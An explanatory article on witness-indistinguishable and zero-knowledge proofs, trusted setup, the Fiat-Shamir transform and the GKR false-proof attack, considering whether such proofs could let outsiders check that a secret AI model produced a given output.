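# Witness-Indistinguishable Proofs Without Trusted Setup, and Whether They Can Make AI Outputs Checkable by Outsiders

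## Statements, witnesses and what it means to check a claim

A cryptographic proof is a piece of data, or an exchange of messages, that one party (the prover) uses to convince another (the verifier) that a claim is true. The best-known kind, the zero-knowledge proof, reveals nothing except that the claim is true. A witness-indistinguishable proof guarantees less. If several different secrets would each establish the claim, nobody can feasibly tell which one the prover used. This weaker guarantee allows a proof that fits in one message, needs no trusted party to set it up, and can't be forged even with unlimited computing power. Cryptographers have used such proofs to design an election in which no false tally can be accepted. A newer question is whether the outputs of a secret AI model could carry the same guarantee.

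A company, the provider, runs an AI model whose behaviour depends on a long list of numbers, the weights W. The provider keeps W secret but publishes a commitment C, which fixes W without revealing it. A customer sends an input x, and the provider returns an output y, claiming that the model with the weights committed to in C produced y from x. The problem is how an outsider can check this claim without seeing W or trusting the provider.

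*NanoZK* (Wang, 2026), which presents a proof system for language models, describes the problem in similar terms. It warns that a dishonest provider might substitute a cheaper model, store the weights at lower precision to save computation, return an old answer from a cache, or make up the output. At present only contracts deter this. The provider could publish W and let everybody rerun the model, but the weights cost an enormous amount to produce, and *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) describes them as core to an AI company's competitive advantage. The provider could instead open its systems to an auditor, but then the stranger has to trust the auditor.

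### Statements and witnesses

The claim that 8,633 is the product of two smaller whole numbers is a *statement*. The pair 89 and 97 is a *witness*, which is secret data that makes the statement easy to check. Someone with the pair needs only one multiplication, while someone without it might divide 8,633 by 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on until reaching 89, the twenty-fourth prime. For a number of six hundred digits, the multiplication is still instant, but no published method lets an ordinary computer find the factors in a reasonable time. A statement may have several witnesses. For example, 2 × 15, 3 × 10 and 5 × 6 all show that 30 is a product of two smaller whole numbers.

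*Non-interactive Zaps and New Techniques for NIZK* (Groth, Ostrovsky and Sahai, 2006) gives a general definition that starts from a relation R, a test that a computer can run efficiently on a pair (s, w). If (s, w) passes, w is a witness for the statement s. A statement is true when it has at least one witness. If witnesses are also reasonably short (their length grows no faster than some polynomial in the length of s), R is an *NP relation*, and NP is the class of all problems of this form.

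Under this definition, the provider's statement is that there exist weights W and a random value r such that C is the commitment to W made with r, and the program run with W on input x gives output y. The values C, x and y and the program are public. The witness is the pair (W, r). Anyone given the witness can check the statement by recomputing C and rerunning the model.

Designers have some choice about which data goes in the statement and which in the witness. Wang lets the customer's input be either public or part of the witness. If it is part of the witness, an auditor sees only a commitment to it. When a language model samples its words at random, as many do, the statement must also fix the random seed, since otherwise many different outputs would count as correct.

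Computer scientists were treating "this program, on this input, gives this output" as a statement to prove long before anyone wanted to hide a model. In *Computationally Sound Proofs* (2000), Micali built a theory around statements of the form (M, x, y, t), meaning that the machine M, given x, outputs y after t steps. Nothing in such a statement is secret, so a verifier with enough time could simply run M, and the proof saves that time. In the provider's case, the verifier could not rerun the model even with unlimited time, because it does not have W.

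### Completeness and the grades of soundness

The simplest way to prove an NP statement is to send the verifier the witness, which the verifier then checks. *Gödel in Cryptography* (Ilango, 2025) gives the example of proving that a Sudoku has a solution by revealing the solution, which spoils the puzzle. Apart from revealing the witness, this proof has every property we want, and it is the standard against which other proofs are judged.

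One of these properties is *completeness*: if the statement is true and the prover follows the rules, the verifier accepts. The other, *soundness*, concerns false statements and dishonest provers. Kuykendall and Zhandry, in *Towards Non-Interactive Witness Hiding* (2020), point out that soundness is a property of the verifier alone, since a cheating prover need not run any prescribed program. Soundness comes in three grades.

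*Perfect soundness* means that the verifier never accepts a false statement, whatever the prover sends. Even a prover with unlimited computing power cannot cheat, because no proof of a false statement exists that the verifier would accept. Handing over the witness is perfectly sound. For example, the witness for the claim that a number is composite can be two factors greater than 1 whose product is that number, and a prime has no such factors.

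*Statistical soundness* allows a cheater to succeed by luck, but with a probability small enough to ignore. *Notes for Lecture 10* (Zhandry and Zhang, 2021) contains a standard example. The statement to be proved is that the points of a network can be coloured with three colours so that no line joins two points of the same colour. The prover randomly shuffles the three colours of a valid colouring, locks each point's colour in its own box and hands over the boxes. The verifier picks a line at random, receives the keys for its two ends and checks that the colours differ. They repeat this with a fresh shuffle each round. If no valid colouring exists, at least one line will fail the check however the prover fills the boxes, so with E lines each round exposes the cheater with probability at least 1/E. After λE rounds, the chance of escaping every time is at most (1 − 1/E)^(λE), which is below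 e^(−λ). With 1,000 lines and λ = 40, that is a chance of less than one in 10^17 after 40,000 rounds. Unlimited computing power does not improve these odds as long as the boxes are physical, because the cheater has to fill them before learning which line the verifier will pick.

*Computational soundness* is a weaker kind of guarantee. In Micali's formulation, false statements either have no proofs or have proofs that are practically impossible to find. A cheater with unlimited computing power might well find one, so the guarantee covers only cheaters who cannot solve certain mathematical problems, and it lasts only as long as those problems stay hard. Wang puts the soundness error for a 32-layer model at about 3 × 10^(−37). This figure applies to a provider with limited computing power, and it assumes that nobody can compute discrete logarithms (recover an exponent from the result of a certain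 kind of exponentiation) or find two inputs with the same hash value. It does not account for the chance that these assumptions are wrong.

Such beliefs sometimes turn out to be wrong. In December Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and had always been there. According to the companies, they pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer standards that the US agency NIST has adopted against quantum computers. The companies did not name the affected algorithms, so an outsider cannot tell which computationally sound systems, if any, are affected. This matters for the running example because a proof about an AI output is supposed to hold the provider to account, and for a time two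 AI providers knew something about the hardness of these problems that the public did not. Discoveries of this sort cannot undermine the soundness of a perfectly sound proof.

In cryptography, a *proof* system is sound against every cheater, and a system with only computational soundness is an *argument*, as Groth, Ostrovsky and Sahai explain in *Perfect Non-Interactive Zero Knowledge for NP* (2006). Not everyone keeps to this distinction. Wang speaks of zero-knowledge proofs throughout, although the system is an argument by this definition. By contrast, *Sable* (2026), a system for language models with public weights, has "argument" in its title.

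### One message or many

The colouring protocol is *interactive*. The prover and verifier exchange messages, and the exchange convinces the verifier because the prover cannot predict the verifier's choices. Someone who reads the record afterwards cannot rule out that the two agreed on those choices beforehand, so the protocol is a poor way to convince strangers. A *one-message* proof is a string, like a proof in a textbook, that the prover can publish once and anyone can check years later. A provider with millions of customers, or an election authority, needs a one-message proof.

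Ilango notes that a perfectly sound verifier does not need interaction. If no choice of random questions can lead the verifier to accept a false statement, then a fixed list of questions is just as safe, and the prover can answer the whole list in a single message. In the other direction, suppose that the proof is one message, there are no public parameters, and the check involves no random choices. Then a cheating prover cannot succeed by chance. Either an acceptable string for a false statement exists, and unlimited computing power will find it, or none exists. Statistical soundness is therefore no longer a separate grade, and soundness must be either perfect or computational.

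Most practical systems instead use the Fiat-Shamir transform to reduce the interaction to one message, with a hash function generating the verifier's questions. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* uses this transform and produces an argument.

### Commitments

The locked boxes and the envelope around W are both *commitments*. The prover publishes a value that fixes some data without showing it. The prover can later open the commitment by revealing the data and the randomness used to create it. A commitment should be *hiding*, so that nobody learns the data before the opening, and *binding*, so that the prover cannot open it to anything else. Each property can hold perfectly or only computationally.

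An example with small numbers shows both kinds. In *Secrecy and Verifiability*, an introduction to electronic voting, Keeler and Smyth (2026) encrypt a vote with the ElGamal scheme, and the ciphertext can serve as a commitment. All arithmetic is on remainders after division by 23, and the numbers 5 and 8 are public. To seal the value m = 2, the voter picks a random r = 3 and publishes the pair (5^3, 5^2 × 8^3), which comes to (10, 12). Among the exponents from 0 to 21, only 3 turns 5 into 10, so the first entry fixes r, and the second entry then fixes m. No other opening exists, so the commitment is *perfectly binding*. But anyone can find r by trying all 22 exponents, and then read the vote. With numbers hundreds of digits long, this search becomes infeasible, so the hiding is computational.

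The committer can instead publish the single number 5^m × 10^r, again as a remainder after division by 23. With m = 2 and r = 1 the result is 20. With m = 1 and r = 16 it is also 20, and for every m from 0 to 21 exactly one r gives 20. The number therefore carries no information about m, so the commitment is *perfectly hiding*. But a committer who works out that 10 = 5^3 can open it to any value, and only the difficulty of that calculation at realistic sizes prevents this.

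No commitment can be both perfectly hiding and perfectly binding. If the published value reveals nothing about the data, it must be compatible with every possible content, so a cheater with unlimited computing power can open it to any of them. If it can be opened to only one content, an observer with the same power can try every possibility until one fits. Zhandry and Zhang add that a commitment cannot have the weaker, statistical versions of both properties either.

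The choice of commitment matters for the provider's claim. Wang's commitment to the weights W is a hash value, or digest. A small model with 124 million weights, at 16 bits each, takes up about two billion bits, while a common digest has 256, so an astronomical number of weight files must share each digest. The statement "there exist weights with this digest that give y on x" is therefore almost certainly true even when y is wrong, and even a perfectly sound proof of it would give no protection against a provider who could find a colliding file that gives y. Certainty about the output requires a perfectly binding commitment, which cannot be shorter than the committed data because different data need different commitments. Such a commitment hides W only computationally, so anyone who breaks the underlying problem in twenty years can recover W from the old commitment.

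### Who can do the checking

In research on electronic voting, Keeler and Smyth adopt two definitions of verifiability from earlier work by Smyth, Frink and Clarkson. *Individual verifiability* means that a voter can check that the authority has collected their ballot. *Universal verifiability* means that anyone, voter or not, can check that the announced outcome matches the votes in the collected ballots. *Cryptographic Security Analysis of E-voting* stresses that the two together are neither sufficient nor necessary for end-to-end verifiability, the assurance that the result reflects what the voters chose.

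*(Universal) Unconditional Verifiability in E-Voting without Trusted Parties* (Gallegos-Garcia, Iovino and colleagues, 2016) combines universal verifiability with perfect soundness, meaning that the probability of a fake tally escaping detection is zero. A later version by Iovino, Rial and colleagues adds the condition that everyone must see the same ballots, which requires a public bulletin board that the authority cannot secretly alter. Without a trustworthy board, only individual verifiability remains.

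An AI provider could exploit the same gap by showing one commitment to customers and another to a regulator. *Sable* therefore assumes a registry that publishes the commitment to the model's weights when the model is released. With this registry, a customer can check the answer they received, which corresponds roughly to individual verifiability. An outsider who obtains x, y and the proof can check it too.

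### Three wishes

An outsider to the provider or the election authority would like a single published message to meet three conditions. It should keep the witness secret. It should be perfectly sound, so that any claim it proves is certain to be true. And it should not require anyone to trust a third party, whether an auditor or whoever generated the proof system's public parameters.

Any two of these properties can be achieved together. Handing over the witness gives certainty without a trusted party, but reveals the secret. Wang's system keeps the weights hidden and needs no trusted setup, but is sound only against a provider with limited computing power. One of the systems that Groth, Ostrovsky and Sahai published in 2006 is both zero-knowledge and perfectly sound, but it requires someone honest to generate a string of parameters for the prover and verifier to share. Ilango cites a theorem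 that Goldreich and Oren published in 1994, which rules out having all three if "secret" means zero-knowledge in the full sense.

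## Why zero-knowledge proofs need a setup

Goldreich and Oren (1994), in *Definitions and Properties of Zero-Knowledge Proof Systems*, proved the theorem that rules out having all three properties. The theorem depends on the exact meaning of "revealing nothing". Under the standard definition, which Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff gave in the 1980s, a verifier learns nothing from a conversation that it could have made up by itself. The program that makes up the conversation is called a *simulator*. A proof system is *zero-knowledge* if every efficient verifier, honest or not, has an efficient simulator that receives only the statement and produces records that no efficient test can tell from records of real conversations. ("Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the length of the input.) The definition covers only true statements and doesn't specify what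 a simulator does with a false one.

In the colouring protocol, with digital commitments as the boxes, a simulator can produce a realistic record without knowing a valid colouring. It picks one of the 1,000 lines at random, seals two different random colours in the boxes at its ends, and fills the other boxes with anything. Then it gives the boxes to the verifier's program. If the program picks the prepared line, the simulator opens the two boxes and keeps the record. If not, it resets the program and starts again. This takes about 1,000 attempts on average. The finished record shows two different colours and many sealed boxes, just like a real one. A prover can't use this method to cheat a live verifier, because it can't discard the failed attempts.

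The method works equally well on a network that has no valid colouring. Goldreich and Oren observe that in every known zero-knowledge protocol, the simulator produces convincing records whether or not the statement is true. They also strengthen the definition by letting the verifier use information from earlier conversations and giving the simulator the same information. Without this addition, two protocols that are each zero-knowledge can leak something when one runs after the other.

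### One message and no shared parameters

Suppose now that the proof is a single string and the prover and verifier share no parameters. The verifier sends nothing, so the simulator has no questions to guess and no program to reset. The simulator just takes a statement and outputs a string. Anyone can run it on a statement s and apply the verifier's ordinary check to the output, with fresh random numbers if the check uses any.

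If s is true, the simulated string will almost certainly pass the check. If simulated proofs failed noticeably more often than real ones, the check would be an efficient way to tell them apart, which the definition rules out. If s is false, the string will almost certainly fail, because soundness applies no matter who made it. Anyone could therefore find out efficiently, without a witness, whether s is true, so no such simulator can exist for statements whose truth is hard to determine.

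Goldreich and Oren's results also cover arguments, which need to be sound only against efficient provers. The simulator is an efficient program, so if its strings passed the check for false statements, it would be a cheating prover of the kind that computational soundness rules out. The results don't depend on any unproven assumption.

If the commitment to the weights is perfectly binding, the AI provider's statements are hard to decide. Anyone who could decide whether the committed model returns y on input x could learn the model's outputs without the provider, by testing candidate answers until one was correct. A commitment that hides the weights has to prevent this.

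Allowing the verifier one message is not enough either. Suppose the verifier draws a random number r, computes a question q from it and sends q to the prover, who replies. A dishonest verifier might instead forward a question that somebody else supplied, without knowing r. Goldreich and Oren's stronger definition requires a simulator for this verifier too, and that simulator must answer q without r. Anyone can then decide whether s is true by drawing r, giving the simulator only q, and using r to check the answer. If s is false, a simulator whose answer passed this check could be used as a prover to cheat the honest verifier.

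This argument fails for the original definition, in which the verifier brings no earlier information. Under certain assumptions about the hardness of computation, *Lower Bounds for Non-Black-Box Zero Knowledge* (Barak, Lindell and Vadhan, 2004) rules out, for that definition, two-message zero-knowledge proofs for the hardest problems in NP in which the verifier always accepts true statements. The paper does not rule out two-message zero-knowledge *arguments*, and shows that they would exist if a form of a conjecture by Micali were true.

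A zero-knowledge protocol for a hard problem cannot have perfect soundness, however many messages the two parties exchange. If the verifier never accepts a false statement, no accepted conversation about a false statement exists, so a simulator cannot produce one. For a true statement, the simulator nearly always does. Running the simulator and checking the verdict would therefore again separate true statements from false ones. So the colouring protocol must leave some chance of cheating, as must any other zero-knowledge protocol for the same problem, unless the problem is easy after all.

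Ilango also quotes an intuitive argument from Barak, Ong and Vadhan for why a one-message proof reveals something. Whoever receives the proof can pass it on, and so gains the ability to convince others of the same statement.

### A shared string with a trapdoor

A *common reference string* (CRS) avoids the impossibility. Somebody generates and publishes a string that the prover and verifier both use. The definition of zero-knowledge changes because the simulator now generates the string as well as the proof. It can generate the string together with a secret, the *trapdoor*, which it uses in place of a witness.

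*NIZKs with an Untrusted CRS* (Bellare, Fuchsbauer and Scafuro, 2016) describes a system in which the trapdoor is easy to see. The system uses a pseudorandom generator G, a public function that stretches a random seed of, say, 128 bits into 256 bits that nobody can feasibly tell from truly random bits. The CRS contains a random 256-bit string σ. To prove a statement s, the prover makes a witness-indistinguishable proof that either s is true or σ is the output of G on some seed.

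There are 2^128 seeds and 2^256 possible strings, so an honestly drawn σ is an output of G with probability at most 2^(−128), or about 3 × 10^(−39). Otherwise, the second half of the longer statement is false, so a sound proof of the whole statement establishes s. The simulator, however, picks a seed and sets σ to the output of G on that seed. The seed is then a witness for the second half, so the simulator can prove the longer statement without knowing anything about s. Nobody can feasibly tell that σ is not random or which half the proof relied on.

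The simulator's proofs pass the check even when s is false, so running it no longer shows whether s is true. But a person can do what the simulator does. Someone who generates σ from a seed and keeps the seed can forge a proof of any statement, and the forgery looks no different from an honest proof. For systems with a shared random string, Kilian and Petrank state that completeness, soundness and zero-knowledge all depend on someone actually choosing the string at random.

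In some systems the trapdoor also lets its holder recover the witness from an honest proof. It is therefore risky to let either the AI provider or its critics generate the string, since the provider may be able to forge claims about its outputs, and a regulator or competitor may be able to extract the weights.

### When an attacker chooses the parameters

In early papers, researchers paid little attention to who would generate the string. Bellare and colleagues recall suggestions such as the digits of π or "a random string in the sky". They took up the question after evidence emerged that an intelligence agency had tampered with supposedly trustworthy parameters elsewhere in cryptography.

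The US National Security Agency (NSA) designed Dual EC, a random number generator that became an official standard. Its public parameters are two points P and Q on an elliptic curve. In 2007 Shumow and Ferguson pointed out that anyone who knows the number s for which P = sQ can predict the generator's output. The NSA responded that it had generated the points in a secure, classified way. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 showed that Dual EC was part of a systematic effort to subvert standards. A year later, researchers demonstrated how to use such a trapdoor to break TLS, the protocol that protects web traffic.

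Bad parameters have undermined a proof system as well as Dual EC, a random number generator. Zero-knowledge contingent payments let people sell information, such as the solution to a Sudoku, for cryptocurrency. In the reference implementation, the buyer generated the parameters so that the seller could not forge proofs. Campanelli, Gennaro, Goldfeder and Nizzardo showed in 2017 that a buyer who generated malicious parameters could learn something about the solution from the seller's proof before paying.

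Bellare and colleagues worked out which guarantees can hold when the string is malicious. Soundness can't hold if the system is zero-knowledge, even if it is zero-knowledge only for honest strings. An attacker can run the simulator's generator, publish the string it produces and keep the trapdoor. If the system were still sound under this string, simulated proofs would pass for true statements and fail for false ones, so anyone could decide hard statements by running the simulator, as in the one-message case.

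Soundness can survive tampering with the string if the system only has to be witness-indistinguishable. Groth, Ostrovsky and Sahai had already constructed a one-message witness-indistinguishable proof that uses no string, so an attacker gains nothing by tampering with one. Its witness indistinguishability still rests on a hardness assumption about certain elliptic curves.

A designer who cares more about the prover's secret can use a system by Bellare and colleagues that remains zero-knowledge under a malicious string but is sound only under an honest one. It needs the strong assumption that nobody can produce certain triples of curve points without knowing one of the exponents behind them. Their system with σ needs weaker assumptions, but under a malicious string it guarantees only that the proof still hides which witness the prover used. Neither system would satisfy an outsider who suspects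 the provider of having chosen the string, because the outsider needs soundness even when the string is malicious.

### Three meanings of "no trusted setup"

Developers who advertise a proof system as having no trusted setup sometimes mean only that users need not trust any single person. In a *ceremony*, many participants generate the string together, each contributing a secret number and then destroying it. The arithmetic from the commitment example, with remainders after division by 23, shows how this works. One participant secretly picks 3 and publishes 5^3, which is 10. The next secretly picks 7 and publishes 10^7, which is 14. The result equals 5^21, but with numbers of realistic size, nobody can work out the combined exponent unless the two participants pool their secrets. *CRS-Updatable Asymmetric Quasi-Adaptive NIZK Arguments* describes a refinement that Groth and others introduced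 in 2018. Anyone may add a contribution later, anyone can check that the contributions have the right form, and one honest contribution is enough for both soundness and zero-knowledge.

A person who takes part in a ceremony and destroys their own secret has good reason to rely on the result, but someone who uses it years later has to believe that at least one participant was honest. Bellare and colleagues doubt that this is a safe assumption. They ask who would perform the setup and why anyone should trust them, given the evidence in Snowden's documents that companies had cooperated with the NSA, willingly or under court orders.

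A *transparent* system has no secret to destroy. Its parameters come from public randomness or a hash function, and anyone can repeat the derivation. In the perfectly hiding commitment 5^m × 10^r, a designer who chose the 10 could secretly know which power of 5 gives 10 and use it to cheat. If the designer replaces the 10 with a number derived from the hash of a well-known phrase, nobody, including the designer, knows the corresponding power unless they can compute it.

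In the strictest sense, "without trusted setup" means that there are no parameters, and the system consists only of the prover's and verifier's programs. Two examples are handing over the witness and a *NIWI*, which is a one-message witness-indistinguishable proof without setup. Since there are no parameters, nobody could have hidden a trapdoor in them. However, by Goldreich and Oren's theorem, a one-message proof without setup cannot be zero-knowledge for hard statements.

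Many transparent systems seem to contradict the theorem because their designers call them zero-knowledge, even though their proofs are one message long and their only parameter is a fixed hash function. The way they use the hash function explains this apparent contradiction.

### Fiat-Shamir and the random oracle model

Fiat and Shamir proposed their transform in 1986. In the colouring protocol with 1,000 lines and 40,000 rounds, the prover prepares the boxes for all the rounds at once, then hashes the statement and the boxes together, stretching the output to give one line for each round. This list replaces the lines that the verifier would have chosen. The prover opens the corresponding boxes and publishes everything, and anyone can recompute the hash to confirm the list. The prover cannot easily adapt the boxes to the list, because changing a single box changes the whole list.

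However, a prover who computes the hashes alone can retry in private. A cheater whose colouring breaks the rule at just one line would almost certainly fail against a live verifier, but with private retries can expect to succeed after about 2.4 × 10^17 attempts, which is within reach of specialised hardware. Using 100,000 rounds raises the expected number of attempts above 10^43.

Cryptographers analyse such systems in the *random oracle model* to show that a cheater can do no better than retry. They replace h with an imaginary black box that gives a random output for each new input and the same output whenever that input is repeated. The prover cannot look inside the box, so it cannot predict a question before querying the box.

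The zero-knowledge claim relies on the same model. In the proof, the simulator controls the box. It chooses the questions first, prepares commitments to suit them, and then declares the questions to be the hash of those commitments. This power to set the box's outputs replaces the trapdoor in a CRS. Nobody has this power over a real, fixed hash function, so Goldreich and Oren's argument again shows that if the one-message proofs are sound, no simulator exists. These proofs may still reveal nothing of practical use, but they are proved zero-knowledge only in the model, and the guarantee extends to the real system only by analogy.

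Soundness can also fail when a real hash function replaces the black box. Barak and colleagues mention that the Fiat-Shamir transform fails completely when the original protocol, with a fixed number of rounds and openly random questions, is zero-knowledge against every verifier. One such verifier chooses its questions by hashing the prover's messages. Its simulator produces, without a witness, an acceptable conversation in which every question is the correct hash value, and this conversation is a forged Fiat-Shamir proof. In *On the (In)security of the Fiat-Shamir Paradigm* (2003), Goldwasser and Kalai present secure identification schemes that the transform turns into insecure signature schemes whichever hash function one uses. Practitioners could set such examples aside because their inventors had designed the protocols to fail.

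### The attack on GKR

*How to Prove False Statements* (Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov, 2025) made that defence harder to maintain by attacking a standard protocol that developers use in practice. The protocol builds on GKR, an interactive proof by Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum for computations that proceed in layers. Each layer is a list of numbers computed from the previous layer by addition and multiplication. A list of two numbers (a, b) defines a line with height a at position 0 and height b at position 1. Two different lists give two different lines, which meet in at most one place. If the prover claims a wrong output, the claimed line and the true line will almost certainly have different heights at a random position r. Longer lists work in a similar way, with more variables. The protocol then uses a series of further random questions to reduce the claim about the height at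 r to a claim about the previous layer, and so on down to the input. When part of the input is a secret witness, the prover commits to it at the start. The prover never has to commit to the layers in between, which is one of the protocol's main attractions.

After the Fiat-Shamir transform, r is the hash of a digest of the program, the claimed output and the commitment to the witness. Khovratovich and colleagues wrote a program that computes this hash itself, in four steps:

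1. Take the witness w and treat it as the digest of a program.
2. Compute the commitment to w.
3. Hash w, the output (0, 0) and the commitment, and call the result γ.
4. Output the pair (γ, γ − 1).

The two numbers in the output always differ by one, so no witness can lead to (0, 0). The cheating prover claims that one does, and uses the program's own digest as w. The hash inside the program then has the same inputs as the hash that determines the verifier's question, so r equals γ. The true output gives the line γ − X, which is zero at X = γ, and the false output (0, 0) gives a line that is zero everywhere. The two lines agree at the only position the verifier checks, so the prover can complete the rest of the proof honestly. In the interactive protocol, the verifier would draw r only after the prover had fixed the witness, so r would almost never equal γ.

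Writing the digest into the program would change the program and therefore the digest. Supplying it as the witness avoids the circle.

A second construction is more worrying for anyone who wants to check a provider. Khovratovich and colleagues show that, for any program and any false output on some input, a cheater can write another program that computes the same function but comes with an acceptable proof of the false output. The new program first computes the right answer y, then γ, and ends with a switch that selects y whenever its two control values differ by one. The real control values are γ and γ − 1, so the program always returns y. The cheater pretends that they are 0 and 0, which would select the false output. The program would pass an auditor's tests on any number of inputs, and only an inspection of its code could reveal the problem.

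For the attack to work, the program must have enough layers to compute both the hash function and the commitment. The cheater must be able to choose the program, or at least how it is written, and feed it a suitable witness. The attack also exploits the prover's not committing to the intermediate layers. Banning programs that contain the hash function is not enough, because a general-purpose program that runs any code it receives as input can be made to compute the hash. The cheater doesn't even need to choose such a program, although some versions of this attack require an impractically large number of layers.

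Bruce Schneier replied in *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol* that the result is exciting as theory but will not lead to practical attacks. He says it extends a long-known problem to situations that are slightly less weird but still highly contrived, and he considers extending it to "natural" ones a separate problem. The cryptographer Eylon Yogev disagreed, arguing in Quanta Magazine's *Computer Scientists Figure Out How To Prove Lies* (2025) that criminals could easily use the attack to steal money.

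The risk depends largely on who writes the program. An honest programmer has no reason to include the four steps above, and nobody has shown that ordinary programs are vulnerable. But soundness is supposed to hold against dishonest provers, and an AI provider usually writes the code that runs its own model. Programs that contain the hash function also have legitimate uses. To compress many proofs into one, developers prove that a program has checked the earlier proofs, and that program has to recompute their hashes. An outsider is safer when the program is a short public description of a standard neural network, with only the weights secret, than when it is thousands of lines of the provider's own code.

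Khovratovich and colleagues suggest ensuring that the programs in question cannot compute the hash, either by choosing a hash function that needs more layers or by limiting the layers in the program. Committing to some of the intermediate values would allow such a limit. They know of no attack on systems with these protections, but whether the protections suffice is an open question. In *Towards a White-Box Secure Fiat-Shamir Transformation* (2025), Arnon and Yogev work toward a version of the transform that would be secure with a concrete hash function. For interactive *proofs*, as opposed to arguments, cryptographers have constructed hash functions that make the transform provably sound under strong assumptions, but some of these functions are far from practical.

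Other work addresses simpler mistakes. *Fiat-Shamir Transformation* (Orrù, 2026), a draft for an internet research group, sets out a common procedure for applying the transform, so that developers don't each have to invent one. In 2012 Bernhard, Pereira and Warinschi found that the online voting system Helios had left the statement out of the hash, and that under plausible circumstances malicious parties could exploit this to tamper with an election result. A standard procedure can prevent an omission like that, but it does not stop a program from computing the hash.

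### A weaker zero-knowledge with no setup

Ilango found a way to recover much of zero-knowledge without any shared string. Krajíček (2026) briefly describes the construction in *A proof complexity perspective on effectively zero-knowledge proofs*. It resembles the system with σ, but replaces the random string with a *tautology* ψ, a logical formula that is true for every assignment of true and false to its variables. The prover gives a NIWI proof that either s is true or some assignment makes ψ false. Since no such assignment exists, an accepted proof establishes s with certainty.

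If some assignment did make ψ false, it would be a trapdoor, and a simulator could use it just as it used the seed of σ. Ilango chooses tautologies that have no short proof in some fixed logical system, such as the standard axioms of mathematics. The logical system then has no short proof that the trapdoor, and with it the simulator, does not exist. Ilango calls a proof system with this property *effectively zero-knowledge*. It is consistent with Goldreich and Oren's argument, which shows only that either the soundness is imperfect or there is no simulator. Neither alternative has a short proof in the logical system.

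The weaker notion is enough for most purposes because it keeps every property of zero-knowledge whose violation an efficient test could detect. For example, a proof does not help anyone find a witness. The construction assumes that NIWIs exist and that computers can efficiently solve essentially the same problems with or without randomness. It also requires a form of a 1989 conjecture by Krajíček and Pudlák, which says roughly that for every logical system there is an easily generated sequence of tautologies that have no short proofs in that system.

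Ilango told Scientific American that a system whose insecurity nobody can prove is "basically secure for all practical purposes", but Krajíček sees a problem with soundness. A verifier who reasons within the chosen logical system cannot prove that all the formulas in the sequence are tautologies, and so has to take the soundness of the proofs on trust. If the verifier adds that claim as an axiom, the proofs are no longer effectively zero-knowledge for the enlarged system. There are several candidates for such formulas, but nobody has proved that any of them works. Krajíček avoids these problems by letting the prover and verifier share a random string, which is a form of setup.

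## Witness indistinguishability and what it hides

Ilango's construction and the system with the random string σ both start from a witness-indistinguishable proof and change the statement to get a stronger guarantee. Without that change, witness indistinguishability (WI) may protect the prover's secret well or not at all, depending on which witnesses the statement has.

Feige and Shamir (1990), in *Witness Indistinguishable and Witness Hiding Protocols*, introduced the notion. Their definition amounts to a game:

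1. The adversary chooses a statement and two valid witnesses for it, v and w, and hands all three to the prover.
2. The prover tosses a coin to choose between v and w, and proves the statement with the chosen witness. If the protocol is interactive, the adversary plays the verifier and may break the rules.
3. The adversary guesses which witness the prover used.

Blind guessing succeeds half the time. A proof system is WI if no efficient adversary beats this by more than a *negligible* margin, which is one that eventually falls below 1/n, 1/n^2 and every higher power of 1/n as the length n of the statement grows.

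The adversary knows both witnesses from the start and only tries to work out which one the prover used. If the statement is that 30 is a product of two smaller whole numbers, a prover who prints its factors reveals this choice, because the adversary can submit 2 × 15 and 3 × 10 as the witnesses and see which pair is printed. The colouring protocol hides the choice, because the colours the verifier sees are random whichever valid colouring the prover starts from, and the adversary would have to see inside the closed boxes to tell two colourings apart.

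The prover has to use randomness. If it computed the proof from the witness by a fixed rule, the adversary could work out both possible proofs in advance and compare them with the one it receives. The prover also has to be efficient, because witness indistinguishability becomes trivial otherwise, as *Quantum Statistical Witness Indistinguishability* (2025) notes. A prover with unlimited time could ignore its own witness, search for the first valid one in alphabetical order and publish it as the proof. That proof would be the same whichever witness the prover had received, so it would meet the definition even though it reveals a valid witness in full.

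For a NIWI, Krajíček's definition also requires perfect soundness and a verifier that uses no randomness.

### Zero-knowledge implies WI, but not the reverse

Every zero-knowledge protocol is also WI. The simulator never receives a witness, so its records cannot depend on one. No efficient test can distinguish a simulated conversation from a real one based on v or from a real one based on w, so no efficient test can distinguish the two real conversations.

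A shared random string complicates this argument. A test might lean towards v under half of the possible strings and towards w under the other half. Zero-knowledge only concerns the average over all strings, where the two leanings cancel, so such a test would break WI without directly contradicting zero-knowledge. Feige and Shamir solve this by noting that the tester knows both witnesses. Under any given string, it can produce sample proofs from each witness, see which way the test leans, and reverse the verdict where necessary. The corrected test leans in one direction when averaged over all strings, which zero-knowledge rules out.

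Witness indistinguishability (WI) does not imply zero-knowledge. A product of two different primes has only one pair of factors to serve as a witness, such as 89 and 97 for 8,633. The WI adversary must name two different witnesses, which is impossible here, so every proof system for these products is WI, including one that prints the factors. That system is not zero-knowledge unless factoring is easy.

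### One witness, two witnesses and shared parts

Kuykendall and Zhandry call WI "completely meaningless" for a statement with a unique witness. Such statements are common in cryptography. In *Witness Semantic Security* (2024), Lou, Manohar and Sahai give the example of a company that sends an auditor an encrypted financial document and a proof that the document would pass an audit. If a ciphertext can come from only one document and one choice of randomness, the witness is unique, and a WI proof could contain the whole document. A perfectly binding commitment to an AI model's weights creates the same problem.

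Boyle, Klein and colleagues (2017), in *Securing Abe's Mix-net Against Malicious Verifiers via Witness Indistinguishability*, found the problem in an existing voting system. A mix-net shuffles encrypted votes so that nobody can link a vote to a voter, and the one Abe proposed in 1999 contains many small proofs that the shuffling was honest. Sometimes a proof has only one witness, and if the proof leaks it, a dishonest verifier can break the voters' anonymity.

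WI is much more useful when there are several unrelated witnesses. Suppose a leaked memo comes with a proof that the sender holds either Alice's private key or Bob's. A WI proof hides which key the sender used, even from an investigator who has seized both, because the adversary in the WI security game also knows both witnesses. The proof also cannot include the sender's key, since that would reveal the choice.

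Some statements fall between these cases because their witnesses agree in one part and differ in another. An example is the claim "I hold Carol's key, and also Alice's or Bob's." A proof that reveals Carol's key but hides which of the other two was used is WI, because Carol's key is the same in every witness. Lou and colleagues point out that a WI proof may reveal a fixed part whenever all witnesses share it. What the proof protects therefore depends on what the witnesses have in common as well as how many there are.

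### Combining many proofs

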